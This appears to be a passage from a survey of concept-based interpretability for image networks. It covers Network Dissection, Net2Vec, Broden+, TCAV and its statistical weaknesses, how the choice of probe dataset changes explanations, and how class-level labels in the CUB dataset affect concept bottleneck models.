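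Bau and colleagues also examined networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One network, trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures, had almost no colour detectors. This is some evidence that the colour labels work as intended, because that network never receives colour as input.

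### Net2Vec: combining units

Network Dissection misses any concept that a network represents with several units together. Fong and Vedaldi consider this the normal case, since a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts in a complex scene. In Net2Vec, they kept Broden and the 0.5% threshold but learned a weight for every unit in a layer. They added up the weights of the units active at each location and converted the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A location counts as part of the concept if this number exceeds 0.5. The weights form a vector that represents the concept, similar to a CAV but able to show where in the image the concept is. Schwalbe describes Net2Vec and the CAV as the two cornerstones of research on concept analysis.

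In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of the concepts with masks. In the first layer, it did so for 91.6%. Even simple concepts such as colours scored up to four times as high. In the last layer, performance peaked at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Many units contributed to several concepts. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, for which Broden has no single label.

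Combining units improved the scores of networks trained without human labels by a factor of five to six, compared with two to four for networks trained on labelled images. Fong and Vedaldi take this as a sign that networks trained without labels spread Broden's concepts over more units. Bau and colleagues may therefore have found few object detectors in these networks partly because their method examines one unit at a time.

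However, the two sets of IoU scores are not comparable, because Fong and Vedaldi add up the areas only over images that contain the concept. Activations in other images no longer count against a unit, so they no longer limit the scores for rare concepts. A unit that exactly covers a rare object in its 50 images scores 1, however often it is active elsewhere. A high score for "dog" therefore does not show that the combination stays inactive in photographs without dogs. Fong and Vedaldi address this with a second task, in which they learn weights for deciding whether an image contains the concept and test them on equal numbers of images with and without it.

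Net2Vec also worked less well for rare and small concepts. When the combination outlined a concept less accurately than a single unit did, the concept usually had only 10 to 100 training images or covered less than 1% of the image on average. In the yes-or-no task, 103 of the 133 such failures in the last layer involved concepts with at most 20 positive training images. With so few examples, the weights overfit the training images. A more powerful method therefore makes better use of Broden's common concepts, but Broden has too little data for many of the others.

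In Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi also compared masks with image-level labels by using both for the same concepts. When they learned the weights from masks, the vectors closest to "dog" were "cat" and "horse". With yes-or-no labels, the closest were "muzzle" and "paw". This makes sense because a photograph of a dog usually also shows a muzzle and paws, and a yes-or-no label doesn't specify which of them it refers to. A mask separates the dog from its surroundings, so the vector resembles those of other animals. The meaning of a "dog" vector therefore depends on the form of the label as well as on the images.

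### Broden+

Xiao and colleagues wanted to train a single network to recognise scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures, but found Broden too unbalanced for this. Ten images of a class may be enough for checking units but are hardly enough for training. Their revised version, Broden+, has 57,095 images, with 51,617 used for training and 5,478 for validation.

They raised the minimum for objects to 50 images and a total of 50,000 pixels, and the minimum for parts to 20 images. They also merged materials with few examples, combining "stone" with "concrete" and "clear plastic" with "opaque plastic", and dropped those still below 50 images. They removed conceptually inconsistent objects and parts by hand, and mapped the scene names to the 365 categories of Places, a large collection of scene photographs.

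| Category | Broden | Broden+ |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 365 |
| Object | 584 | 335 |
| Part | 234 | 152 |
| Material | 32 | 26 |
| Texture | 47 | 47 |
| Colour | 11 | none |

The rows of Xiao and colleagues' statistics for Broden+ add up to 1,002 classes, but one row contains 77 "objects with parts", which are presumably already among the 335 objects. Without them, the total is 925. Xiao and colleagues do not say why the colours are missing. They had little reason to keep them, since a program had produced the colour labels and a network trained on them would only learn to imitate that program.

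Broden+ offers a cleaner vocabulary for concept analysis, with fewer unusable concepts, but it cannot be used to look for colour detectors in early layers. Small concepts also remain a problem. The minimum of 50,000 pixels is less than the area of one 250-by-250-pixel picture, and an object can reach it by averaging 1,000 pixels per photograph across 50 photographs.

### The cropped version and its errors

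Many researchers who use "Broden concepts" do not use the masks. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, built a bank of 170 concepts, many adapted from Broden. The bank includes objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blurriness. For each concept, they trained a CAV on 100 images with it and 100 without it. To explain why a network misclassified a picture, their method looks for a few concepts that would correct the answer if the network's activations contained more or less of them.

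Abid and colleagues tested their method on networks with a known flaw, such as one whose training images showed dogs only in snow, so that it failed on dogs elsewhere. In 20 such tests, the concept responsible was among the top three explanations for 70% to 100% of the mistakes. As in Network Dissection, the result depends on the vocabulary. Another network's training images showed dogs only on beds. When "bed" was removed from the concept bank, the explanations for that network's mistakes were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard". These hint at the cause, but a user would have to guess that it was beds.

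In *Hide and Seek* (October 2026), Tokas, Nair and colleagues reported that 27 of the 170 concepts (16%) had wrong labels. They had used a version of the bank made up of image crops, and became suspicious when their first experiments gave inconsistent results. For each concept, they tested whether SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, could tell the positive images from the negative ones. When they looked at the images for the worst-scoring concepts, they concluded that the labels were wrong. They had expected these to be concepts that SigLIP could not recognise.

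The 27 concepts include "beak", "eye", "eyebrow", "mouth", "faucet", "knob" and "handle", and four scenes, "bathroom", "bedroom", "dining room" and "street". Tokas and colleagues show sample images of each but do not report what share of each concept's images is wrong. They inspected only the concepts with the worst scores, so the other 143 may contain errors too few to be noticed.

The list is evidence against the cropped bank, but only weak evidence about Broden's original masks, which Tokas and colleagues did not examine. Cropping can make a correct label wrong, as when a photograph labelled "bedroom" is cropped to show only a lamp. A mask can also mark a knob precisely, while a rectangular crop around it may show mostly cupboard door. Errors in the original labels could have produced some of the same results, and distinguishing the two causes would require comparing the crops with their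 masks.

The people checking the words may also have misunderstood some of them. An apron can be a garment or the board beneath a table top, and Xiao and colleagues use the second sense when they describe a coffee table. "Inside arm" and "outside arm" probably refer to armchairs. If so, the images may match the labels, but not the meaning that SigLIP or a reader would give them. The mistake would then be reducing a label to a word without its context, which Broden also does when it merges labels.

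Tokas and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because they propose a method that needs no concept labels. It uses SigLIP to find the part of an image that shows a concept, hides that part, and measures how much the network's output changes. But they removed all 27 concepts with errors before comparing their method with others that learn from the bank, which should have helped the others.

The audit also exposes a weakness in the usual way of checking such a bank. Abid and colleagues kept only concepts that their classifiers could recognise in at least 70% of held-out images, and 168 of the 170 passed. If the crops are the same images, at least 25 of the 27 faulty concepts must have passed. A classifier can learn whatever the images labelled "knob" have in common, such as cupboard doors, and will find the same thing in held-out images with the same fault. None of the concepts planted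 in the 20 tests is among the faulty ones, so the main results of Abid and colleagues probably stand. But the faulty concepts were still in the bank, and anyone who applies it to a new network may get "knob" as an explanation for a mistake unrelated to knobs.

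## Hand-gathered example sets and the choice of probe dataset, 2018 to 2023

A researcher using Broden can study only the concepts it contains. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method for which Kim and colleagues introduced the CAV, removed this limit. The user defines a concept by gathering images that show it. For "curly", these might be pictures of hairstyles and textures. The concept need not appear in the network's training labels, and the user needs no masks.

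Kim and colleagues collected their own examples from Broden, LFW, ImageNet and a search engine. Using 30 search results per concept, they found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier image generated from a network, which showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

They also tested TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions at the bottom, which were wrong more often in some training sets than in others. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see how far each had relied on the text. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns.

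A concept vector can also pick up other features that its example images share. Kim and colleagues trained a CAV on ImageNet pictures for "CEO" and used it to rank photographs of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which may relate to chief executives' suits and ties. Such rankings are an easy way to find biases in a set of examples. The user also has to decide what kind of image defines the concept. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* that the examples for a colour could be plain patches or coloured objects. If many of the red objects are vehicles, the vector for "red" will partly represent vehicles. Pfau and colleagues therefore advise taking equal numbers of images from each class.

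### From "striped" to "zebra"

In the zebra example, the CAV *v* points from the activations of random photographs towards those of striped ones. Kim and colleagues define a photograph's sensitivity to stripes as ∇*h* · *v*, the slope of the zebra score *h* along *v*. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity, and a t-test over the repeated runs checks whether the average score differs from 0.5.

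In a hypothetical layer with three activations, the first rises with stripes, the second with any regular pattern, and the third when a surface fills the picture. The activations average (8, 7, 6) for striped images and (2, 1, 1) for random photographs. The simplest kind of concept activation vector (CAV) is the difference between the two averages, here (6, 6, 5).

For one zebra photograph, the gradient ∇*h* is (1, −0.5, −0.2), so the zebra score rises with the first activation and falls with the other two. The sensitivity is 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, so the photograph counts as a yes. Another photograph has the gradient (1, −0.5, −0.8) and a sensitivity of 6 − 3 − 4 = −1, so it counts as a no. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs count as a yes, the TCAV score is 0.9.

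Kim and colleagues found that, in real networks, "striped" was consistently the most important texture for "zebra" among those they tested. "Dotted" also scored high in one layer of GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, but that result failed the significance test.

### How the negatives change the vector

In the invented layer, the CAV contains as much "regular pattern" as "stripes", because random photographs usually have neither. Suppose the user replaces the random photographs with pictures of dots and meshes, which average (2, 7, 6). The difference is now (6, 0, 0), which contains only stripes. Both zebra photographs now have a sensitivity of 6, so the second changes from no to yes, although the network and the striped images have not changed.

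Kim and colleagues call this a relative CAV, and used such vectors to compare textures for "zebra". Their result therefore shows only that stripes matter compared with other textures, not compared with everything else. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) likewise describes the vector as pointing from the activations of the negative concept to those of the positive one. Using random photographs also requires choosing a collection to draw them from. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) calls the choice of non-concept data "rather arbitrary" and warns that scores may depend strongly on it.

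In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and took their concepts from derm7pt, a dataset of skin lesions in which experts labelled clinical features as regular, irregular or absent. With random lesion images as negative examples, the classifiers for these features reached only 50% to 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With images labelled "absent" as negative examples, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%.

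But some vectors with opposite meanings now resembled each other. "Regular vascular structures" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and of zero or less with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because the two concepts share their negatives. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because if both vectors start from lesions without visible vessels, both will contain "vessels present". A user interested in regularity needs irregular vessels as negatives.

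Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of negatives gave vectors that could support meaningful TCAV scores, even though with both sets irregular features counted towards malignancy, as a doctor would expect. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents the intended concept.

The position of the concept in the example images matters too. When Nicolson and colleagues greyed out parts of striped images to leave stripes only in the middle or only at the edges, the CAVs gave most weight to the striped regions. Flipping the images at random is a simple precaution, and it improved the accuracy of their vectors for rulers and dark borders in the skin photographs.

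### A weakness in the significance test

Repeating the training with new random photographs protects against an unlucky draw of negatives, but the folder of positives stays the same, so its peculiarities affect every run. With 500 runs, a t-test can detect even a tiny but consistent deviation from 0.5.

Pfau and colleagues tested for false alarms using concepts that seemed unrelated to the class, such as colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". TCAV's t-test gave a significant effect in every layer they examined. They proposed replacing it with a permutation test, in which they shuffled the concept labels among the images and trained vectors on the shuffled labels. A concept counts as significant only if its score is further from neutral than nearly all the scores from shuffled labels. They also replaced the slope with the actual change in the network's output after a larger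 step along the vector. With both changes, and a correction for testing several layers, they had no false alarms.

The permutation test alone did not solve the problem. For sharks, before the correction, it still gave false alarms in 60% of cases with TCAV's own sensitivity measure and 13% with the new one. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that calling these alarms false relies on intuition, because nobody knows whether the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks. Stripes could reasonably count as evidence against a shark. Still, a test that finds an effect everywhere cannot help a user choose between concepts.

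### How stable the vectors and scores are

A user may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how much of this variation comes from the random photographs. In the simplest case, a CAV is the difference between the average for the positive images and the average for the *N* random images. The positive images are fixed, so only the second average varies, and its variance is proportional to 1/*N*. They proved the same rate for CAVs from logistic regression, a common type of linear classifier.

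They checked it on "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each *N* from 10 to 300, they trained 50 vectors on different sets of *N* random images and measured the vectors' spread. It shrank roughly as predicted as *N* grew, so using 300 random images instead of 30 cuts the variance to about a tenth.

The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, fell at first but then levelled off in many settings. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to photographs whose sensitivity is close to zero. Each photograph counts as either a yes or a no, so a tiny change in the vector can flip the result for these photographs, however precise the vector is. They recommend one large random set for users who need a stable vector, for example to adjust a network's behaviour. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random images among many runs and averaging the results.

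*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) disagrees with dividing the random images among runs. Suppose that when all the random images are used together, the sensitivity of one photograph is on average two standard deviations above zero, so it is positive 98% of the time. Dividing the images among five runs makes each vector noisier, which reduces the average to 0.9 standard deviations above zero and the share of positive results to 81%. Averaging more runs makes the score more stable but also pulls it towards 0.5.

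One proposal is to train a single vector on all the images and replace the yes-or-no vote with a graded one. In one version, a sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5, and a sensitivity one standard error above zero counts as 0.84. Another version has the same average as the procedure that divides the images, with no greater variance, provided the sensitivities follow a normal distribution. In practice, this proposal is compatible with the recommendation to average over runs, because averaging makes sense with the original yes-or-no score and the graded vote removes the main reason for it.

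Using more random images makes a vector more repeatable but not more accurate. As *N* grows, the vector settles on a direction that depends on the folder of positives and the collection supplying the negatives. Schnoor and colleagues showed this with the bird photographs in CUB. For each attribute, they built one reference vector by comparing all birds that have it with all birds that lack it, and a second by making the comparison within each species and averaging the results. Because attributes are more common in some species than in others, the first vector can partly represent species. The two vectors sometimes gave considerably different shares of positive sensitivities, which the graded vote cannot correct.

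Scores can also depend on the layer. In a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues separated striped from other images with over 96% accuracy in every layer they tested. But stripes appeared to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer and have no effect in earlier ones. Across 16 concepts and six classes, most layers gave the same result on whether a concept counted for or against a class. For 14% of the concept-class combinations, though, at least a quarter of the layers gave a different result from the rest. Nicolson and colleagues advise testing several layers.

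### One network explained with two datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the effect of changing the whole probe dataset. With each of three methods, they explained the same ResNet18, trained to recognise the 365 scene categories of Places, once using the 19,733 images that Broden takes from ADE20k and once using the 10,103 it takes from Pascal.

The simplest method learns to predict the network's answer from only the concepts labelled in each image, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts small. For an ice hockey arena, the main concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, and "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. "Dog" was important for recognising a corn field with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

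These differences are real, but the method exaggerates them. When two concepts usually appear together, a penalty of this kind tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slight difference in the data can change which one it keeps. For bedrooms, both datasets gave "bed", followed by "lamp" and "blind" for one and "sofa" and "bedclothes" for the other; either list fits a bedroom. "Plaything" and "road" are harder to justify as descriptions of ice hockey, and probably appear because Pascal has few relevant labels.

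The next method, Network Dissection, gave 60 of 123 units very different names when run with the two datasets. The two names are related for the first two units in this table, but not for the other three.

| Unit | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal | IoU in ADE20k | IoU in Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | airplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
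| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |

A unit may respond to several things, such as pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this possibility, but found that the name a unit received from one dataset usually scored below the cut-off of 0.04 in the other.

Base rates are another explanation, because Network Dissection limits the score a rare concept can reach, and dogs are much rarer in ADE20k (0.5% of images) than in Pascal (12.0%). If dogs filled a tenth of each picture in which they appear, a unit that responds perfectly to dogs could reach an IoU of about 0.42 in Pascal but only 0.10 in ADE20k, where most of its activity would have to fall outside dogs. A less perfect dog unit could easily get a different label in ADE20k. Some of the 60 disagreements may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than from ambiguity in the units.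 Either way, a user with only one of the datasets would misunderstand what such a unit does.

### Different vectors for the same concept

For the third method, TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs for 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the two datasets' combined images. They measured each CAV's quality by its AUC, the chance that the CAV ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it.

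| Concept | Cosine similarity of the two vectors | AUC in ADE20k | AUC in Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 96.6% | 93.0% |
| Box | 0.086 | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Pole | 0.059 | 89.0% | 79.3% |
| Bag | 0.006 | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| Rock | −0.024 | 92.6% | 82.8% |
| Mean of all 32 | 0.087 | 92.0% | 88.1% |

The paper's text gives the mean similarity as 0.078, possibly because someone swapped two digits. With either figure, the vectors for the same concept are almost perpendicular, although each vector separates its own dataset well.

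A ResNet18 represents each image as 512 numbers before its final layer, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. If the vectors come from that layer, the two for "ceiling" are clearly more alike than random ones, while those for "bag" and "rock" are not.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different contents are responsible, and give base rates as an example. Base rates explain the result for dogs better than the one for chairs, which appear in similar shares of ADE20k's images (16.7%) and Pascal's (13.5%). A concept's surroundings may matter more than its frequency. If rocks mostly appear on beaches in one dataset and on mountains in the other, one vector will partly represent sand and the other snow.

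Many directions may also work equally well. Suppose two units both respond to every rock and to nothing else. A vector that uses only the first unit is perpendicular to one that uses only the second, yet both detect rocks perfectly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their probes on a real network separated the training images for every concept without error, because the layer had far more dimensions than there were images. Many boundaries then fit the data, and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, can affect which one training finds.

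Vectors with a low cosine similarity can still give similar TCAV scores, and users rely on the scores, so a low similarity does not prove that the explanations contradict each other. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared several ways of finding a vector, some of which picked up visibly different features. For "car", one responded to wheels and roads and another to shiny metal. Yet when they computed TCAV scores for "dog" across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all the methods showed the same rise for dog breeds, and their scores were strongly correlated.

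Two measurements would help to decide between the explanations. The first is the similarity between vectors trained on two halves of ADE20k. If that is also close to 0.1, changing the dataset is not the main cause. The second is how well the ADE20k vector for "rock" finds rocks in Pascal. If it does about as well as Pascal's own vector, the two vectors are different ways of detecting the same thing. If it fails, at least one of them has learned the surroundings.

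### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

An explanation such as "the network recognised a bathroom because it saw a toilet" assumes that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet18 trained to recognise ImageNet's objects. They compared how accurately the concepts and the classes were predicted, using average precision normalised to the same base rate.

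| Probe dataset | Median for concepts | Classes to explain | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 7.6% | Places365 scenes | 37.5% |
| CUB | 2.3% | CUB bird species | 65.9% |

An explanation might still use only the easy concepts, so Ramaswamy and colleagues examined ten random scenes with a method that splits a class score into contributions from concepts. Every scene had at least one concept among its top five that was harder to learn than the scene. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". For "water park", three of the five concepts were easier than the scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

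The percentages are very low partly because Ramaswamy and colleagues set the base rate to that of the classes, 1 in 365 for Broden and 1 in 200 for CUB. A classifier might find 80% of the images with a concept and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If the concept appears in a fifth of all images, 80% of the flagged images contain it, but if it appears in 1 in 200, only 7% do. A median of 2.3% therefore doesn't mean that the classifiers for CUB's concepts are useless at the rates at which those concepts occur.

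The comparison also favours the classes. All the scene network's layers were trained to recognise scenes, whereas each concept had only a linear classifier on features learned for another task. Using features from a scene network instead made no significant difference. Many Broden concepts have very few images, and normalising the base rate corrects the score for rarity but does not add training examples. Wrong labels also lower the score, and Koh and colleagues tried to remove them from CUB by majority vote.

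Even a fair comparison would leave a gap in the argument, because a class can be easier to recognise than any of its parts. Suppose a network has five independent clues to a bathroom, each correct 70% of the time. A majority vote among them is correct 84% of the time, so the network could recognise bathrooms by their fittings without reliably detecting any single fitting. Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding is better read as a warning about individual explanations. If nobody can show that the network detects screen doors, an explanation that mentions them needs other evidence.

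### How many concepts people can use

Network Dissection uses all 1,197 of Broden's concepts, and Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112. To find out how many concepts people can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw ten images, ticked the concepts present in each one and guessed which of four scenes the network had predicted. Different groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and another group saw ten example images for each scene instead of a list of concepts.

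| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

With more concepts, participants took longer and missed more of them, but they guessed the network's answer about equally well with 8 concepts and with 32. The concepts' advantage over example images was small relative to the variation in individual results, which had standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

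The proposed limit of 32 comes mainly from a separate question about preferences. Participants saw the simplicity and correctness of explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, and chose the one they liked best. Only 6% chose 64, while 82% chose 8, 16 or 32. The exact limit partly reflects the options, since there was nothing between 32 and 64. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers looking for faults may accept longer explanations.

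The limit applies to the number of concepts a person has to read, so a probe dataset can contain many more. A method can search a thousand concepts and show the user the eight that matter most. If Broden were reduced to 32 concepts, its vocabulary would again lack suitable names for some units and mistakes.

### Matching the probe data to the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset with a distribution similar to that of the network's training data. They admit that this is difficult because researchers have little to choose from besides Broden and CUB, and they call for more and better datasets. For the three methods they ran on ADE20k and Pascal, their evidence comes from only one scene network.

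Hand-gathered image folders are easier to match to the network's training data. Pfau and colleagues usually take their concept images from the validation set, the images held back when training the network. To define "red", for example, they suggest the 100 validation images with the most intense red. These are the kind of image the network was trained for, whereas plain colour patches are not and may produce activations unlike those in normal use.

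However, matching the probe images to the training data can make concepts harder to separate. If the training photographs nearly always show dogs in snow, the probe images will too, and a CAV for "dog" may partly represent snow. The user can separate the two by adding dogs on grass and snowy scenes without dogs, but the probe images then differ from the training data, which Ramaswamy and colleagues advise against.

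## The CUB bird dataset from 2020: species labels in place of what each image shows

The main alternative to Broden is CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds), a collection of bird photographs released in 2011. It is the standard test for concept bottleneck models. In 2020, Koh and colleagues replaced its labels for individual photographs with one set of labels per species, and later evaluations of bottleneck models mostly use their version. The change makes the concepts easier to predict, but it also lets a model predict them correctly without using information from the parts of the bird they describe.

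### One worker per photograph

CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, about 59 per species. In October 2026, Saralajew, Poeta and colleagues described the original labels in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. One Amazon Mechanical Turk worker per photograph recorded whether each of 312 attributes was present and gave a certainty score from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely).

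The attributes form 28 groups, such as bill shape, wing colour and head pattern. *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, from the PyTorch Concepts software library for concept-based models, lists them all. Colours make up 239 of the 312 attributes, because most parts of the bird have fifteen colours to choose from. The vocabulary is finer than Broden's in one respect, because it has a single concept for a yellow nape, whereas Broden labels a pixel "yellow" and "neck" separately.

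Wu and colleagues measured how often two workers agreed on CelebA's labels, but nobody can do this for CUB because only one worker labelled each photograph. Some mistakes are still obvious. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, yet the worker marked attributes of its body and tail as present.

### The vote within each species

Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by taking a majority vote on each attribute within each species. They then dropped attributes that were present in too few species, which left 112.

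Suppose workers marked "red breast" in 35 of a species' 60 photographs. The majority vote then labels all 60 "yes" for red breast, which changes the label of the other 25. Workers may have overlooked a red breast in some of these, and the vote corrects those mistakes. Others may show the bird from behind or show a female with a brown breast, and the new label is wrong for those photographs. If workers had marked only 25 of the 60, all 60 would be labelled "no", including those that clearly show a red breast.

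The 112 concepts do not include "red breast", because too few species have one. No red, orange or green remains for any part. The remaining colours are brown, grey, yellow, black, white and buff, plus blue for the forehead and crown only. The cardinal is one of the 200 species, but an explanation based on these concepts cannot include its red colour. Black is the only remaining eye colour, so the concepts also cannot describe the red-eyed vireo's eyes.

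### Perfect concept scores from the species alone

These labels allow the same shortcut as the animal profiles in AwA2. A model that recognises only the species can look up the concept values in a stored table of 200 species and 112 concepts. If it always recognises the species, it labels every concept correctly, even when the bird's tail is hidden behind a branch. The second stage of a bottleneck model can then recover the species from the concept values, because each species has its own combination.

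A model that recognises the species and then looks up its concept values would lose little concept accuracy when it gets the species wrong, since similar birds share most of their values. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) report in *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for bottleneck models, that an ordinary network identifies 73% of the birds correctly. If the wrong species shares 85% of its values with the right one, a model that looks up the concepts at this level of accuracy will get 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.85, or about 96%, of them right. Five of the six bottleneck models in *CBM-Bench* have a concept accuracy of 95% or 96% on CUB, which is consistent with recognising the species first but does not prove it.

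### Earlier tests of grounding

CUB's keypoints for 15 body parts let researchers check grounding, meaning whether a model bases its prediction about the tail on the tail itself. Saralajew and colleagues summarise three earlier attempts. In 2021, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* mapped the pixels that influenced each concept. For concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour, these pixels covered the whole bird. The maps were individual examples, and Huang and colleagues (2024) later measured grounding by checking whether the peak of each map fell near the keypoint for the correct part. Most concepts in standard bottleneck models failed this test, whichever of eight underlying networks the models used.

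When Raman and colleagues (2025) hid parts of the image instead, concept accuracy in two kinds of bottleneck model changed by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether or not the hidden region was relevant to the concept.

These results could have two causes. A network whose features combine information from the whole image can use any part of it, whatever the labels are. Alternatively, the class-level labels may train the network to use other parts of the image, since a bird can be labelled as having a notched tail even when its tail is hidden. To separate the two causes, Saralajew and colleagues restricted which parts of the image the network could use and trained it with both kinds of label for the same 112 concepts.

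### How far the two kinds of label differ

The class-level label matched the worker's original label for about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers had marked "definitely" raised the match rate to about 84% but left 55% of the pairs.

In 64% to 65% of the disagreements, the worker saw the concept but the class-level label marks it as absent. These cases make up about 12% of all pairs. In about 6% of pairs, the class-level label marks a concept as present that the worker did not see. The vote therefore removes reported concepts more often than it adds unseen ones, although the most intuitive problem with copied labels is that they include hidden parts.

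A model that reproduced each worker's answers exactly would score only 82% against the class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model with much higher concept accuracy must be predicting what is typical of the species. This conclusion assumes that the workers were right. If a worker overlooked a visible yellow breast, a model could match the class-level label by detecting it in the image.

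Next, they tested how well the original labels identify the species. They gave three kinds of classifier the worker's 112 answers for each photograph, without the photograph. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Published bottleneck models reach 70% or more. The class-level labels would have been useless for this test because each species has its own profile, which a classifier could look up.

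### Species information outside the concept scores

The gap between 37.5% and 70% means that bottleneck models get information from somewhere else. That information may bypass the concept scores. For example, a concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, and predicts the class from the vectors. Saralajew and colleagues trained a CEM and an ordinary bottleneck model, then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the species from each model's concept scores alone.

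| Model | Labels used in training | Model's own species accuracy | From concept scores alone | From the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | – |
| CEM | image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary bottleneck | image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | – |

A user who reads only the CEM's concept scores misses information that raises accuracy by 7 percentage points with class-level labels and 15 with image-level labels. Nearly all of that information is in the CEM's vectors. For the ordinary model, the difference in accuracy is under 4 points, and some of it may come from differences in how the two classifiers were trained.

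But most of the extra information is in the scores. Even without the vectors, the scores identify the species far more often than the workers' answers do.

### Small image patches

Saralajew and colleagues identified four ways for species information to get into a concept score:

- The network's features may cover the whole image, so a score for the tail can depend on the head or the background.
- All the concepts may share the same features, which encourages the network to use features that help with many concepts at once.
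- The score may depend on the length of the network's feature vector as well as its direction.
- The network may learn to predict the species at the same time, which rewards scores that separate species, whether or not they describe the concept.

They then built a model that avoids all four. It uses BagNet, a network in which each feature depends on a small square of the image and nothing else. Each concept has its own features, and its score is the best match found in any patch. The match is measured by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Training uses only the concept labels. As before, a linear classifier predicts the species from the finished scores. The following results are for class-level labels and images of 224 by 224 pixels:

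| What each feature can see | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Even the largest patch covers only 2% of the image. Going from the whole image to patches of this size lowers concept accuracy by about 5 percentage points and species accuracy by 29. Training the 33-pixel model on species as well raised its species accuracy to 55%, but its concept scores then described the birds less accurately, with concept accuracy falling to 71%.

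A separate experiment examined vector length. An ordinary model calculates the score for concept *i* as ‖*w*ᵢ‖ ‖*g*‖ cos *θ*ᵢ, where *g* is the feature vector of the image, *w*ᵢ is the concept's weight vector and *θ*ᵢ is the angle between them. The two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores, and images with a long feature vector tended to activate many concepts at once. Fixing both lengths at 1 stopped this, but species accuracy collapsed from 40% to 3%. (The model in this experiment was much weaker than the others to begin with.)

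Saralajew and colleagues note that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the workers' answers support, and take this as a sign that the restricted scores carry about as much species information as the concepts should. The similarity may be a coincidence, however, because the two figures come from different labels, and the same restricted model reaches only 25% when it is trained on image-level labels. A network limited to tiny patches is also likely to be worse at recognising anything, as its falling concept accuracy suggests. They acknowledge that switching networks may change more than the image area each feature covers. Training the same BagNet directly on species would show how much of the drop comes from a weaker network.

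### The head in place of the wing and tail

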